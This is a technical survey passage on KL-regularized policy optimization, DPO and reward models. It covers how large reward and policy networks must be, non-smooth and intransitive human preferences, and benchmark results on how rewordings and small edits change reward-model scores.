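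π*(z|x) = π_ref(z|x) · exp( (V(xz) − V(x))/τ ), with V(x) = τ log E[ exp(r/τ) | x ],

where the expectation covers every way in which π_ref might continue x. V is called a soft value function, because it gives extra weight to continuations with high rewards without considering only the best one. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that training on individual tokens in this way requires the soft value at every prefix, whereas a method that works with complete responses needs only their rewards and the soft value of the prompt.

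Suppose a response consists of two tokens, each A or B, and all four responses are equally likely under π_ref. Only AB has reward 1, the others have 0, and τ = 0.5. After A, exp(r/τ) averages (e² + 1)/2 ≈ 4.19, and after B it is 1. The probability that the optimal policy starts with A is therefore 4.19/5.19, or 81%. The method in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) also combines a fixed language model with a value function, but it uses the ordinary average reward under the reference model as the value. With the same τ, it would start with A 73% of the time.

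Learning the policy directly doesn't remove the need for this computation. *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization* (2024) notes that any two of the optimal policy, the soft Q and the soft V determine the third. In the formula above, comparing π* with π_ref shows how much each token changes V. A network that outputs the right token probabilities must therefore represent these changes in some form, even if it wasn't trained to predict values.

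The number of continuations can be enormous. *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation* (2020) studies models of the same form as π*, with a vocabulary of 50,096 tokens and continuations of 40 tokens, so the exact sum has about 10¹⁸⁸ terms. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) gives a simpler example, the probability that a text of a given length will end in the word "love", which is also intractable to compute exactly. *Predictive Querying for Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2022) reports that such questions about sequence models are NP-hard in general. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) distinguishes predicting the next token, which can be efficient, from conditioning exactly on a property of the complete text, which can still be hard. According to *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026), an ordinary language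 model avoids computing the sum by using a network to model its result directly. The network then has to be large enough to approximate that result.

V can be much harder to compute than the reward, as a version of the 3-SAT environment shows. The prompt lists conditions on n variables, and the response sets the variables one by one. The reward is 1 if the assignment satisfies every condition and 0 otherwise, and π_ref chooses each value at random. The reward is easy to check, but the exact value of V at the prompt gives the number of assignments that satisfy the conditions, and counting them is at least as hard as deciding whether any exist.

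The difficulty matters less when the penalty is strong. With 100 variables and a single satisfying assignment, that assignment noticeably affects the first token only if exp(r/τ) is comparable to 2¹⁰⁰, which requires τ to be about 0.014 or less. For larger τ, the optimal policy hardly differs from π_ref, so a policy that ignores V is nearly optimal.

We can also sample from π* with only the networks for π_ref and r, without a network for V. We draw a complete response from π_ref, keep it with probability exp((r − r_max)/τ), where r_max is the highest possible reward, and otherwise draw again. The responses that we keep follow π* exactly. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this takes at most e^(1/τ) draws on average, which is about 7 for τ = 0.5 and 22,000 for τ = 0.1. As with planning, this method uses extra computation at each decision in place of a larger network.

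### When the policy class is too small

The formula for π* assumes that the policy can be any distribution over responses. A network with fewer parameters than there are prompt-response pairs can't represent every such distribution. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* analyzes this case.

In a 2025 analysis, the reward model can represent the true reward, but the policy network can't represent the optimal policy, π*. The analysis refers to an earlier observation that the optimal policy may be more complicated than the reward.

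A limited policy is a particular problem for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO rearranges the formula for π* to treat τ log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) as the policy's score for a response, then fits these scores to the comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proves that if no policy in the class has the right scores, DPO finds the closest scores available, where closeness depends on how often each pair of responses appears in the data.

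In their example, three responses have true rewards 2, 3 and 1, and the policy has one parameter θ. Its probabilities are proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, and it starts at θ = 0, where it is uniform. Since the second response is the best, θ should be negative. But suppose almost all comparisons are between the first and third responses. The first is better by 1, and DPO matches this difference by setting τθ = 1, so θ = 0.1 when τ = 10. This makes the best response less likely and lowers the average reward from 2 to 1.97. Maximizing the penalized reward directly gives θ ≈ −0.05 and an average reward of 2.02.

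More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the example already assumes unlimited comparisons and perfect training. If most comparisons were between the first and second responses, DPO would also find θ ≈ −0.05. A second parameter would solve the problem too, since two parameters can represent every distribution over three responses with nonzero probabilities. Training a separate reward model avoids this failure even with one parameter. If the reward model is accurate, maximizing the penalized reward can't lower the average reward below that of the starting policy.

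Gopalan and colleagues propose a fix called AuxDPO, which gives each response in the training data an extra adjustable number. These numbers absorb the part of the reward that the policy can't represent, and a penalty keeps them from absorbing the rest. The theory covers only small changes from the starting policy (large τ). In one experiment, they trained Llama 3.1 8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model, on general preference data and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. Its accuracy rose from 25% to 27% with DPO and to 39% with AuxDPO. This fits the theory but doesn't prove that eight billion parameters were too few, because the extra numbers may also have helped training in other ways.

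### Linear regions in trained policies

The constructions show how complicated an optimal policy can be, but not how complicated trained policies are. In *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (2022) measured the complexity of trained ReLU policies that control simulated robots. Such a policy divides the states into regions and is linear within each. The researchers counted how often the robot's path through the states crossed from one region into another.

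Researchers trained networks of 18 shapes, with 32 to 192 hidden units in one to four layers, on four robots. All the networks learned to perform close to the best results known at the time. For HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot with 17 inputs and six outputs, the largest network has only about 10,000 parameters.

The number of region crossings per unit of distance was roughly proportional to the number of hidden units and slightly higher in deeper networks. Along the final policy's path, it rose by only about 50% during training. Paths from random actions crossed regions about as often, so training did not concentrate the regions along the policy's path. Value networks developed in much the same way, as did policies trained with a different algorithm after the early stages. When networks instead learned by imitating a trained policy, the number of crossings did not generally increase.

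Most of these tasks involve walking, running or swimming in a repeated cycle, and Cohan and colleagues caution that other tasks may give different results. A lunar landing task, which has no such cycle, gave similar results. Controlling these robots well evidently doesn't require the exponential number of pieces that a deep network can produce, and ordinary training doesn't produce that many.

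## Where human preferences are not smooth

Luo and colleagues, among others, assume that the true reward is smooth when they estimate how large a reward model needs to be. For β = 1, this means that inputs close together in the chosen coordinates get similar scores. Whether this holds depends on the coordinates as well as on people's preferences, because the same preferences can be smooth in one set of coordinates and rough in another.

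For texts of limited length, every reward is Lipschitz in some coordinates. There are only finitely many such texts, so if they all have different coordinates, the Lipschitz constant K is the largest ratio of score difference to distance among all pairs. Suppose each text has 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, and each position has 50,000 coordinates, one of which is 1 and the rest 0. Any two different texts are then at least √2 apart, so every reward between 0 and 1 has K ≤ 0.71, even a random one. But this encoding has five million coordinates, so for ε = 0.1 the formula ε^(−d/β) gives 10^5,000,000 cells.

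At the other extreme, we could use the true score as the only coordinate. The reward then has K = 1 in one dimension, but computing the coordinate is as hard as computing the reward itself. Smoothness helps only if K and the number of coordinates are small and the coordinates are easy to compute.

### Small edits and hard rules

Changing a few characters in a text can reverse how people judge it. "Take this with alcohol" and "Do not take this with alcohol" share most of their words, and a dose of 50 mg differs from one of 5 mg by a single digit. If a text's coordinates mostly reflect which words it contains, the two texts in each pair are close together, but their scores should be far apart.

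A proof with 100 steps, one of them false, is another example. If the coordinates are averages over the steps, the false step moves them by about 1% of their range, while a score for correctness drops from 1 to 0. K is then about 100. If there is instead one coordinate per step, equal to 1 when the step is valid and 0 when it isn't, a single ReLU computes the score:

max(0, x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀₀ − 99).

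Its slope in each coordinate is at most 1. The hard part is now computing the coordinates, since someone or something still has to check each step.

Hard rules create jumps at a threshold. If a prompt sets a 500-word limit, the 501st word breaks it. If length is measured in thousands of words, neighboring lengths are 0.001 apart, so a penalty of 1 for breaking the limit gives K = 1,000. For a continuous quantity, such as a robot's speed, no K is large enough, and a ReLU network must be wrong by at least half the jump somewhere near the threshold, as with classifiers.

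### Strict priorities

Some preferences over continuous quantities cannot be represented by any score, even one with jumps. Suppose people compare responses by safety first and use helpfulness only to break ties, and both qualities can take any value from 0 to 1. Economists call such preferences lexicographic, because a dictionary orders words the same way, by the first letter and then by the next. Gerard Debreu showed in 1954 that no real-valued function can represent them.

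Suppose a score U(x, y) represented these preferences, where x is safety and y is helpfulness. At each safety level x, the most helpful response beats the least helpful one, so U(x, 1) > U(x, 0), and there is a rational number q(x) between these two scores. If x′ is a higher safety level than x, then U(x′, 0) > U(x, 1), so q(x′) > q(x). Each safety level therefore has a different rational number. But there are uncountably many levels between 0 and 1 and only countably many rational numbers, so U can't exist.

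Debreu's article also shows that a score does exist under some conditions. On a space such as the unit cube, preferences have a continuous utility function if they are complete, transitive and continuous. (Debreu later closed a gap in one of the article's proofs.) Complete means that people can compare any two options, and transitive means that if a is at least as good as b and b is at least as good as c, then a is at least as good as c. Continuous means that if every option in a converging sequence is at least as good as b, then so is the limit, and likewise for "at most as good". Lexicographic preferences are not continuous. Let b be a response with safety ½ and helpfulness 1. A response with safety ½ + 1/n and helpfulness 0 beats b for every n, but the limit, with safety ½ and helpfulness 0, loses to b.

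Some ReLU network can approximate any continuous utility function, but Debreu's theorem doesn't establish the function's smoothness β, so we can't derive a network size from it. Any increasing transformation of a utility function represents the same ranking, so we can replace √x, which is infinitely steep at zero, with x. We can't do this with a Bradley–Terry reward model, because the differences between its scores have to match the log-odds of people's choices.

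A single score can represent lexicographic preferences if each criterion has finitely many levels. If safety and helpfulness each have 100 levels, numbered from 0 to 99, the score 100 · safety + helpfulness works. This function is linear, so a network can compute it with three parameters, but its range is large. If one level of helpfulness changes the log-odds by 1, one level of safety changes them by 100, which makes the preference practically certain. A third criterion with 100 levels would require a million different scores, but a 16-bit number can take only 65,536 values.

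### Differences too small to notice

People often can't tell similar options apart. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, pointed out that indifference therefore need not be transitive. His example has 401 cups of coffee, the first with one cube of sugar and the last with five, each with 1% of a cube more than the one before. Someone who prefers one cube to five can't taste the difference between neighboring cups, so they are indifferent between each cup and the next but prefer the first cup to the last.

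In a semiorder, a person prefers a to b exactly when u(a) exceeds u(b) by more than a fixed threshold. The utility u can be smooth, and in the coffee example it could be a straight line. But the person's choice jumps from indifference to preference when the difference in utility crosses the threshold.

No Bradley–Terry scores can fit a person who chooses each of two neighboring cups half the time but prefers the first cup to the last. Neighboring cups would need equal scores, so all 401 cups would have the same score, and the model would predict 50% for the first and last cups too. The model can instead represent a tiny preference at each step. If the odds of preferring the first cup to the last are 50 to 1, each step contributes about 0.01 to the log-odds, and the person picks the less sweet of two neighbors 50.24% of the time. It takes about 42,000 comparisons for the standard error to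 shrink to the size of that 0.24-point difference from 50%.

Models that allow ties keep the smooth utility and add a probability of "no preference" that changes gradually with the difference in utility. Luo and colleagues' theorem covers these models but not those with a sharp threshold, because it requires the logarithm of each outcome's probability to be a smoothly curved function of that difference. Semiorders therefore mainly complicate the link between utility and choice, and hardly affect the size of network needed to approximate the utility.

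### Near-unanimous judgments

When almost everyone agrees, the log-odds become very large. If 99% of people prefer one response, the difference in scores is 4.6. It is 6.9 at 99.9%, 13.8 at 99.9999%, and infinite if agreement is complete. Luo and colleagues rule out an infinite difference by assuming that the true reward has a finite range.

The range of score differences also matters. For the Bradley–Terry model, the bound on the error in the scores includes a factor equal to the largest possible value of 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability. This factor is 9.5 if score differences never exceed 2, but about 22,000 if they can reach 10.

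The score can also be very steep when the probability is smooth. Suppose the share of people who prefer a response is 1 − x/2, for x between 0 and 1. This share is linear in x, but the score is the log-odds, log((2 − x)/x), which grows without bound as x approaches zero. Capping the predicted probability at 99.9% limits the score to 6.9 and raises the average loss by at most 0.001. The capped score still reaches a slope of about 500, but it is steep only near zero, so a network with its breakpoints there can match it to within 0.1 using seven sloped pieces and one flat one.

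### The cost of a steep reward

A steep reward isn't necessarily expensive. In one dimension, two ReLUs produce a ramp of any width δ:

( max(0, x − a) − max(0, x − a − δ) ) / δ.

This function is 0 up to a, rises to 1 between a and a + δ, and stays at 1 after that. The network has seven parameters whether δ is 0.1 or 0.0001, and a smaller δ only makes the output weights larger.

A network needs many more parameters if the reward may be steep anywhere. If f has Lipschitz constant K, then f/K has Lipschitz constant 1, and approximating f to within ε means approximating f/K to within ε/K. The formula gives (K/ε)^d cells, which is K^d times as many as for K = 1. With ten inputs, doubling K multiplies the count by 1,024. The lower bounds grow in the same way, because cones of the same height that are K times as steep are K times as narrow, so about K^d times as many fit into the cube. Even very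 deep networks with many digits in each weight need about K^(d/2) times as many parameters.

Real rules presumably lie between these extremes, since they make the reward steep near certain boundaries and fairly flat elsewhere. The table compares several cases with ten inputs. The first two counts are exact, and the others are calculated with all constants set to 1. The curved boundaries have smoothness 2, and their counts come from Petersen and Voigtlaender's formula for classifiers.

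| Reward | Parameters |
|---|---|
| One flat threshold, of any steepness | 25 |
| 1,000 flat thresholds, with the penalties added up | 24,001 |
| One curved boundary, wrong for 1% of inputs | 10⁹ |
| Ten curved boundaries, wrong for 1% of inputs in total | 3 × 10¹⁴ |
| Any reward with K = 1, to within 0.1 | 10¹⁰ |
| Any reward with K = 10, to within 0.1 | 10²⁰ |

Approximating ten curved boundaries takes far more than ten times as many parameters as approximating one, because to keep the same total error, the network can be wrong on only a tenth as many inputs near each boundary. A deep network can represent many boundaries with few parameters if they repeat a pattern, as in the sawtooth, but there is little reason to expect human rules to do so.

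The number of parameters needed also depends on how the rules interact. If each of 20 rules is a flat threshold and breaking it subtracts a fixed penalty, 40 ReLUs are enough. If breaking one rule can excuse or aggravate breaking others in arbitrary ways, so that every combination of broken rules has its own score, the network has to store about a million values.

### Rewordings that keep the meaning

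A trained reward model can be steep where the true reward is flat, changing its score when only the wording changes. It can also make the opposite error, keeping the same score when an edit makes a correct answer wrong and the true reward drops steeply.

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested ten reward models for the first kind of failure. It used RewardBench, a standard test in which a model should score the better of two responses higher, and altered the texts in 28 ways that should not affect the ranking. The table gives the percentage of pairs that five of the models ranked correctly before and after three of these changes. The homoglyph test replaces letters with others that look identical, such as a Cyrillic "e". The comment test, which applies only to code, adds "# bad" to every line of the correct program and "# good" to every line of the wrong one.

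| Model | Paraphrase | One word deleted | Misleading comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM, 3 billion parameters | 90 → 76 | 90 → 88 | 96 → 10 |
| Skywork Reward, 8 billion | 91 → 75 | 91 → 89 | 93 → 22 |
| InternLM2, 20 billion | 88 → 80 | 88 → 86 | 96 → 56 |
| Skywork Reward, 27 billion | 83 → 68 | 83 → 79 | 80 → 39 |
| Skywork Critic, 70 billion | 92 → 82 | 92 → 90 | 99 → 42 |

Homoglyphs reduced the accuracy of the 70-billion-parameter model from 92% to 59%, although a person would not notice them. Larger models were not consistently more stable.

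Steepness does not explain all of this lost accuracy. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and Wu and colleagues checked only a small number by hand, so some may have changed the meaning. The original scores may also be too high. In RewardBench's mathematics problems, the right answer always appears in a box and the wrong one under a heading. Swapping the two formats reduced the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model from 95% to 73%, because the model had partly learned the format instead of the mathematics.

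*reWordBench* also trains the same network with an added penalty for giving a response and its paraphrase different scores. Averaged over all the changes to ordinary chat responses, the loss of accuracy fell from 15.3 to 7.9 percentage points. On coding and mathematics it fell from 20.7 to 15.8 points, even though the training data contained neither. Accuracy on the original chat pairs dropped from 93.6% to 90.5%. Both versions started from the same language model, so the instability came at least partly from the training rather than from too few parameters.

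Two other audits found similar problems. In *Reward Auditor* (2025), 21 of 26 reward models failed under changes to the prompt and also under changes to the style of the response. Within the InternLM2 family, the audit flagged four of ten kinds of change for the 1.8-billion-parameter model, seven for the 7-billion model and six for the 20-billion model. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a more targeted search that finds the words that most affect a model's score, has a language model replace them with synonyms, and repeats this until the ranking flips. Such a search shows that unstable pairs exist, but not how common they are in ordinary use.

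Reward models for robots have the same weakness. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked models to score 2,390 recordings of real robots from 1 to 5 for progress toward a stated goal. They used 21,673 different wordings of the goals, after discarding any wording that at least one of three language models judged to have changed the meaning. In one case, a model gave the same recording a 1 for "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" and a 5 for "After picking radish, place in pink bowl".

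The table shows how often a recording got a failing score (1 or 2) under one wording and a passing score (4 or 5) under another. The last column covers rewrites that switch between describing the action and describing the desired result.

| Model | Synonyms | Action or result |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion parameters | 15% | 26% |
| Qwen3-VL, 32 billion | 14% | 19% |
| Qwen3-VL, 235 billion | 20% | 26% |
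| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 12% | 21% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 18% | 32% |
| RoboReward, 4 billion | 3% | 9% |
| RoboReward, 8 billion | 3% | 11% |

The first five are general models. The two RoboReward models were trained specifically to score robots, and they were far more stable than general models many times their size. They may have had an advantage, because the team that built them also assembled the benchmark from which Jeung and colleagues took the recordings. The rates also overstate how unstable the general models are on a typical wording, since a recording counts if just one of about nine wordings gets an odd score. GPT-5.1 gave contradictory scores to 30% of recordings in the last column's test, but only 10% of individual rewordings reversed its original verdict.

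### Edits that change the answer

There is less evidence on the opposite failure. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) tested two process reward models, which score the individual steps of a solution, for both kinds of failure. Rephrasing a solution or making it wordier changed the reward by less than 0.1 in the vast majority of cases. When the researchers corrupted the reasoning, Qwen's model lowered its reward by a full point for some solutions but hardly at all for many others. Skywork's model reacted less strongly overall. When the researchers paired solutions with the wrong questions, Skywork's model typically lowered its reward by about 0.8, while Qwen's mostly failed to react.

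A model can be stable under rewording and still miss errors. A test that only rewords texts can't detect this, because a model that gave every text the same score would pass.

RM-Bench, a set of 1,327 test cases, combines the two problems. *RightDiff* (2026) describes each case as pairing a strong response that contains a deliberately inserted error with a weaker response in a more polished style. A model does well only if it gives more weight to substance than to style. A wrong ranking could mean either that the model failed to detect the error or that it detected the error but gave too much weight to style.

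Inserted errors may also be easier to detect than natural ones. To test factual accuracy, *RewardBench 2* (2025) used some wrong answers that were ordinary mistakes by language models and others from models told to make subtle errors. Reward models did worst when all the wrong answers were ordinary mistakes, though the difference was not large and their scores on the different versions of the test were highly correlated.

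Language models that write answers instead of scoring them can also ignore changes that matter. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) altered programming problems and checked whether six models still gave the original solution. With 90% of the prompt removed, the models still passed the original tests in 85% of cases. They probably recognized familiar problems, so the result is weak evidence of how a reward model would treat a new text with one wrong digit.

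### Averaging and better coordinates

One defense of the smoothness assumption is that a reward model learns from many people, whose thresholds differ. Suppose each person subtracts 1 from the score of a response that exceeds their own length limit, and these limits are spread evenly between 300 and 700 words. Each person's penalty jumps, but the average penalty rises in a straight line from 0 at 300 words to 1 at 700. With length measured in thousands of words, the average penalty has a slope of 2.5, while one person's penalty rises by 1 over a single word, a slope of 1,000.

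Averaging people's judgments smooths out the jumps in matters of taste, where people draw the line in different places, but not when everyone draws it in the same place. If the prompt sets a limit of 500 words, or an answer contains a wrong digit that every annotator notices, the average jumps as sharply as each person's judgment. Agreement also pushes the log-odds toward infinity, so the score is steepest where people are most certain.

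The other defense is that reward models start from a language model's internal vectors, which can place a sentence far from its negation and close to its paraphrases. If two texts' scores differ by 1, moving their vectors from 0.01 to 0.5 apart lowers the K that this pair requires from 100 to 2. If the same were true of every such pair, the count for ten inputs would fall by a factor of 50¹⁰, or about 10¹⁷. But the language model then has to be steep, because it must send two nearly identical texts to distant points, and its parameters are part of the total.

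The tests support this defense only in part. The process reward models gave stable scores under rewording and strongly penalized some corrupted solutions, which shows that learned coordinates can separate meaning from wording. But the same models gave high rewards to many other corrupted solutions, and identical-looking letters misled a model with 70 billion parameters. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* offers a partial explanation. In the models it studied, the same vectors mix features that survive rewording with features that don't. When a second network re-expressed the vectors as a larger number of mostly inactive features, the rewordings that had reversed a preference became much easier to recognize. The vectors therefore already contained the information needed to detect many of these failures, but the reward model didn't use it properly when computing its score.

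## Preferences that no single score can represent

A network can approximate even a very rough reward if it is large enough. But some patterns of preference don't come from any reward, so no reward model can fit them, however many parameters it has. The Bradley–Terry model takes the log-odds of each preference to be the difference between two scores. Around any three responses, these differences cancel:

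[r(A) − r(B)] + [r(B) − r(C)] + [r(C) − r(A)] = 0.

Even if people rank the responses consistently, the log-odds of their choices may not add up as a single score per response requires. Suppose people prefer A to B and B to C 60% of the time each. Both preferences have odds of 1.5 to 1, so scores that fit them predict odds of 2.25 to 1 for A over C, or 69%. If people actually prefer A to C 60% or 90% of the time, the ranking A, B, C still agrees with every majority, but no scores fit all three probabilities.

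### The triangle-curl

In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues measure how far preferences are from fitting any set of scores. Let f(y, y′) be the log-odds that people prefer response y to response y′ for a given prompt. The curl of three responses is

curl(y₁, y₂, y₃) = f(y₁, y₂) + f(y₂, y₃) + f(y₃, y₁).

The triangle-curl, I, is the average of the squared curl over prompts and over three independent random responses to each prompt.

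I is zero exactly when the Bradley–Terry model holds. If it holds, the score differences cancel and every curl is zero. Conversely, suppose every curl is zero. Pick any response y₀ and define the score s(y) = f(y, y₀). The curl of y, y′ and y₀ is then

f(y, y′) + f(y′, y₀) + f(y₀, y) = f(y, y′) + s(y′) − s(y) = 0,

because reversing a comparison changes the sign of its log-odds. So f(y, y′) = s(y) − s(y′), which is the Bradley–Terry model. (Strictly, I = 0 allows exceptions of probability zero. To avoid picking one of them as y₀, the proof averages f(y, y₀) over all y₀.)

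When I is not zero, the differences in the averaged score, s*, are still the best mean-square approximation to the true log-odds that any score can give, and their mean squared error is exactly I/3. An error of e in the predicted log-odds raises the expected logistic loss by at most e²/8, so s* has an excess loss of at most I/24 over the lowest loss of any predictor, including predictors that process both responses together.

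A ReLU network also has to approximate s*. If s* has smoothness β ≤ 1 as a function of the d coordinates that describe the prompt and response, Nagler and Langer's approximation theorem gives

lowest excess loss ≤ C · (WL)^(−4β/d) + I/24,

apart from a logarithmic factor in the depth. At a fixed depth, with ten coordinates and β = 1, halving the first term takes 32 times as many parameters. The second term doesn't depend on the network at all.

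The bound also covers DPO, because every score s corresponds to a policy proportional to π_ref · exp(s/τ). Gopalan and colleagues studied DPO policies with too few parameters. A larger network can solve that problem, but it can't remove the triangle-curl.

Wills and colleagues also prove a lower bound of δ²I/6, because an upper bound alone doesn't show that this part of the loss is unavoidable. The lower bound requires every true and predicted probability to lie between δ and 1 − δ, so they cap the scores at ±B and assume that the true probabilities stay away from 0 and 1. For B = 5, δ must be below 0.00005, so the lower bound is less than 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ times I, too small to be informative. The proof needs the cap, but even without it, some excess loss remains whenever I is positive, provided there are finitely many responses and no preference is unanimous. Under those conditions, extreme scores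 only increase the loss.

### A cycle of three responses

Suppose a prompt has three equally common responses, and people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 2/3. Each log-odds is log 2, so the curl is 3 log 2, or about 2.08. The loss is convex in the scores and doesn't change if we rotate the three responses. Averaging the best scores over the rotations therefore can't increase the loss, so equal scores minimize it, and the model predicts 50% for every pair.

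| Quantity | Calculation | Value in nats (I in nats²) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss when predicting 50% | log 2 | 0.6931 |
| Lowest possible loss | entropy of a 2/3 chance | 0.6365 |
| Excess loss, two different responses | difference of the above | 0.0566 |
| Excess loss, two independent draws | 2/3 × 0.0566 | 0.0378 |
| Triangle-curl I | 2/9 × (3 log 2)² | 0.961 |
| Upper bound | I/24 | 0.0400 |
| Lower bound, for δ near 1/3 | δ²I/6 | 0.0178 |

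The factor 2/3 is the probability that two independent draws give different responses, and 2/9 is the probability that three draws are all different. The upper bound is 6% above the true value. The lower bound is less than half the true value, mainly because the proof replaces δ(1 − δ) with δ². Without that step, the lower bound would be 0.036.

Because of the cycle, any strict ranking gets at least one of the three pairs wrong, so it matches at most 56% of people's choices between different responses. A model that predicts each pair separately can match 67%.

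For a network trained on n comparisons, the upper bound has additional terms for estimation error. With 10,000 comparisons, B = 1 and 95% confidence, one of these terms is 0.058. That is more than the excess loss from the cycle, so at this sample size the theorem can't separate the effect of cycles from sampling error.

### Where the inconsistency comes from

Cycles can arise even if every annotator is consistent. Suppose three annotators rank three responses, from best to worst, as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Pooling their choices gives exactly the cycle above, a result known as the Condorcet paradox.

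A single judge can produce the same cycle if the three rankings are for three criteria, such as accuracy, style and length, and the judge prefers whichever response wins on two of them. *ELSPR* (2025) describes this pattern in language models that act as judges, and finds that these models tend to be inconsistent when responses are almost equally good.

Differences in attention are another possible cause. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models the log-odds of a choice as

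η + β · Δ,

where Δ is the difference in quality that the annotator would see after careful thought, β is the attention the annotator pays to it (not the smoothness β), and η is a bias toward one response, for example because of its format. If β is the same for every pair and η is zero, the Bradley–Terry model holds. If β varies between pairs, the curl is generally not zero.

The fitted scores can then rank responses wrongly even when the majority prefers the better response in every pair. Suppose A is the best response and C has a flaw that is obvious next to B but easy to miss next to A. People prefer A to B 51% of the time, A to C 55%, and B to C 95%. When people compare all pairs equally often, Bradley–Terry scores rank responses by their average share of wins. That share is 72% for B and 53% for A, so B gets the highest score although majorities prefer A to both B and C. Adding more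 comparisons or parameters would not change this ranking.

Xing also proves that choices alone can't generally separate quality from attention and bias. A split near 50% may mean that two responses are equally good, or that an important difference between them is hard to notice. Finding the better response takes on the order of 1/(β²Δ²) comparisons, so halving the attention β quadruples the number needed.

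### Richer representations

Most reward models compute the score from an embedding, so responses with the same embedding must get the same score. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) splits the excess loss exactly into two parts. One part comes from the embedding treating different responses as the same. The other comes from inconsistent preferences among the responses that the embedding does distinguish, which no score can fit.

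In the 2/3 cycle example, suppose responses A, B and C have the feature vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). An embedding that contains only the first feature merges A and C. Averaged over the merged responses, every preference becomes 50%, which equal scores fit perfectly, so the agreement cost is zero and the embedding loss is 0.038. Adding the second feature lets the embedding distinguish all three responses, which reduces the embedding loss to zero. But no scores can fit the full cycle exactly, so the agreement cost rises to 0.038.

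Dong and colleagues prove a lower bound for each part. A richer embedding never raises the bound on the embedding loss and never lowers the bound on the agreement cost. They conclude that an embedding of intermediate size may be best. In the example, however, the total doesn't change. With an ideal fit, a richer embedding can never raise the total, because the score doesn't have to use the added features.

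Their experiments used synthetic preferences from several types of annotator and three real datasets: Jester (ratings of jokes), Sushi (rankings of sushi types) and MT-Bench (human judgments of chatbot conversations). They fitted one score to each group of responses that the embedding did not distinguish, then repeated this with more dimensions. As predicted, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate dimension. The total could not rise with an ideal fit, so the rise probably reflects imperfect fitting. For DPO, they evaluated a fixed policy instead of refitting it at each dimension, which alone can make the total rise.

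They also ran ten rounds on synthetic data, alternately fitting the reward and shifting the responses toward higher scores. The total excess loss and the embedding error grew over the rounds, while the agreement cost rose or fell depending on the dimension. Such a process can settle only when all remaining responses have equal scores, since any difference would shift them further. This is more of a concern for training that repeatedly collects comparisons of new responses than for training on a fixed dataset.

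### What training recovers

Training returns scores even when no scores fit the preferences. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that with unlimited data, training finds the closest Bradley–Terry model. This is the model with the smallest average KL divergence between the true and predicted preference probabilities, where each pair is weighted by how often people compare it.

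The choice of pairs can therefore hide a cycle. If people compare only A with B and B with C in the 2/3 cycle, some scores fit both preferences exactly. Those scores predict that people prefer A to C 80% of the time, but people actually prefer C 67% of the time. A test that used only the same two pairs would not reveal this error.

Pukdee and colleagues tested the theorem on 16 synthetic items with two sets of preferences, one that follows the Bradley–Terry model and one that doesn't. The same scores are the closest fit to both sets.

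| Comparisons | Error in predicted probability, Bradley–Terry data | Error in predicted probability, other data |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 6.9 points | 10.2 points |
| 8,192 | 4.3 | 8.1 |
| 131,072 | 2.8 | 6.6 |

The scores approached the same target in both cases. At 131,072 comparisons, the scores from the data that violated the model were slightly closer to the target, so recovering the best scores accurately doesn't guarantee accurate predictions.

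They also show that the Bradley–Terry model holds whenever the preferred and rejected responses to a prompt are drawn independently from two distributions, p₊ and p₋. The score is then log(p₊/p₋). A developer can meet this independence condition by using separate generators for good and bad responses. If the developer creates each preferred response by editing the rejected one, the two are not independent, and the Bradley–Terry model may not fit.

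### How common cycles are

Theory suggests that majority preferences over a large set of responses nearly always contain a cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that if at least three labelers each rank n responses at random, the probability of a Condorcet cycle is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The bound holds both when all rankings are equally likely and under a model that favors some responses.

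Most comparisons can be consistent even when there is a cycle somewhere among many responses. If three labelers rank three responses at random, only 12 of the 216 combinations of rankings produce a cycle, or about 6%. With n responses, the number of triples grows roughly as n³, so the chance of finding at least one cycle grows too. Real labelers agree more than random ones, which makes cycles rarer.

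Most datasets for training reward models can't show how common cycles are, because they have only two responses per prompt. Even with three, it takes many comparisons to rule out a cycle. Standard tests use transitivity as the null hypothesis, so a dataset that is too small will pass. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) reverses the test, so that a positive result is evidence for transitivity. If three responses have a clear order and the better one wins 60% of the time in every pair, the test statistic typically reaches the 5% threshold at about 105 comparisons per pair. If the better one wins 55% of the time, it takes about 420. Passing the test does not show that the Bradley–Terry model fits, because the log-odds around the three pairs may not sum to zero even when the ranking is consistent.

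The best direct evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two language models' answers. Xing found that the log-odds of these votes deviate from every Bradley–Terry fit by more than sampling noise can explain.

This rules out a single score per model for those votes, but it doesn't show that the majorities form cycles. The votes also come from different people with different prompts. If one model is better at code and another at essays, combining the votes can produce inconsistent log-odds even if a score fits the answers to each prompt perfectly.

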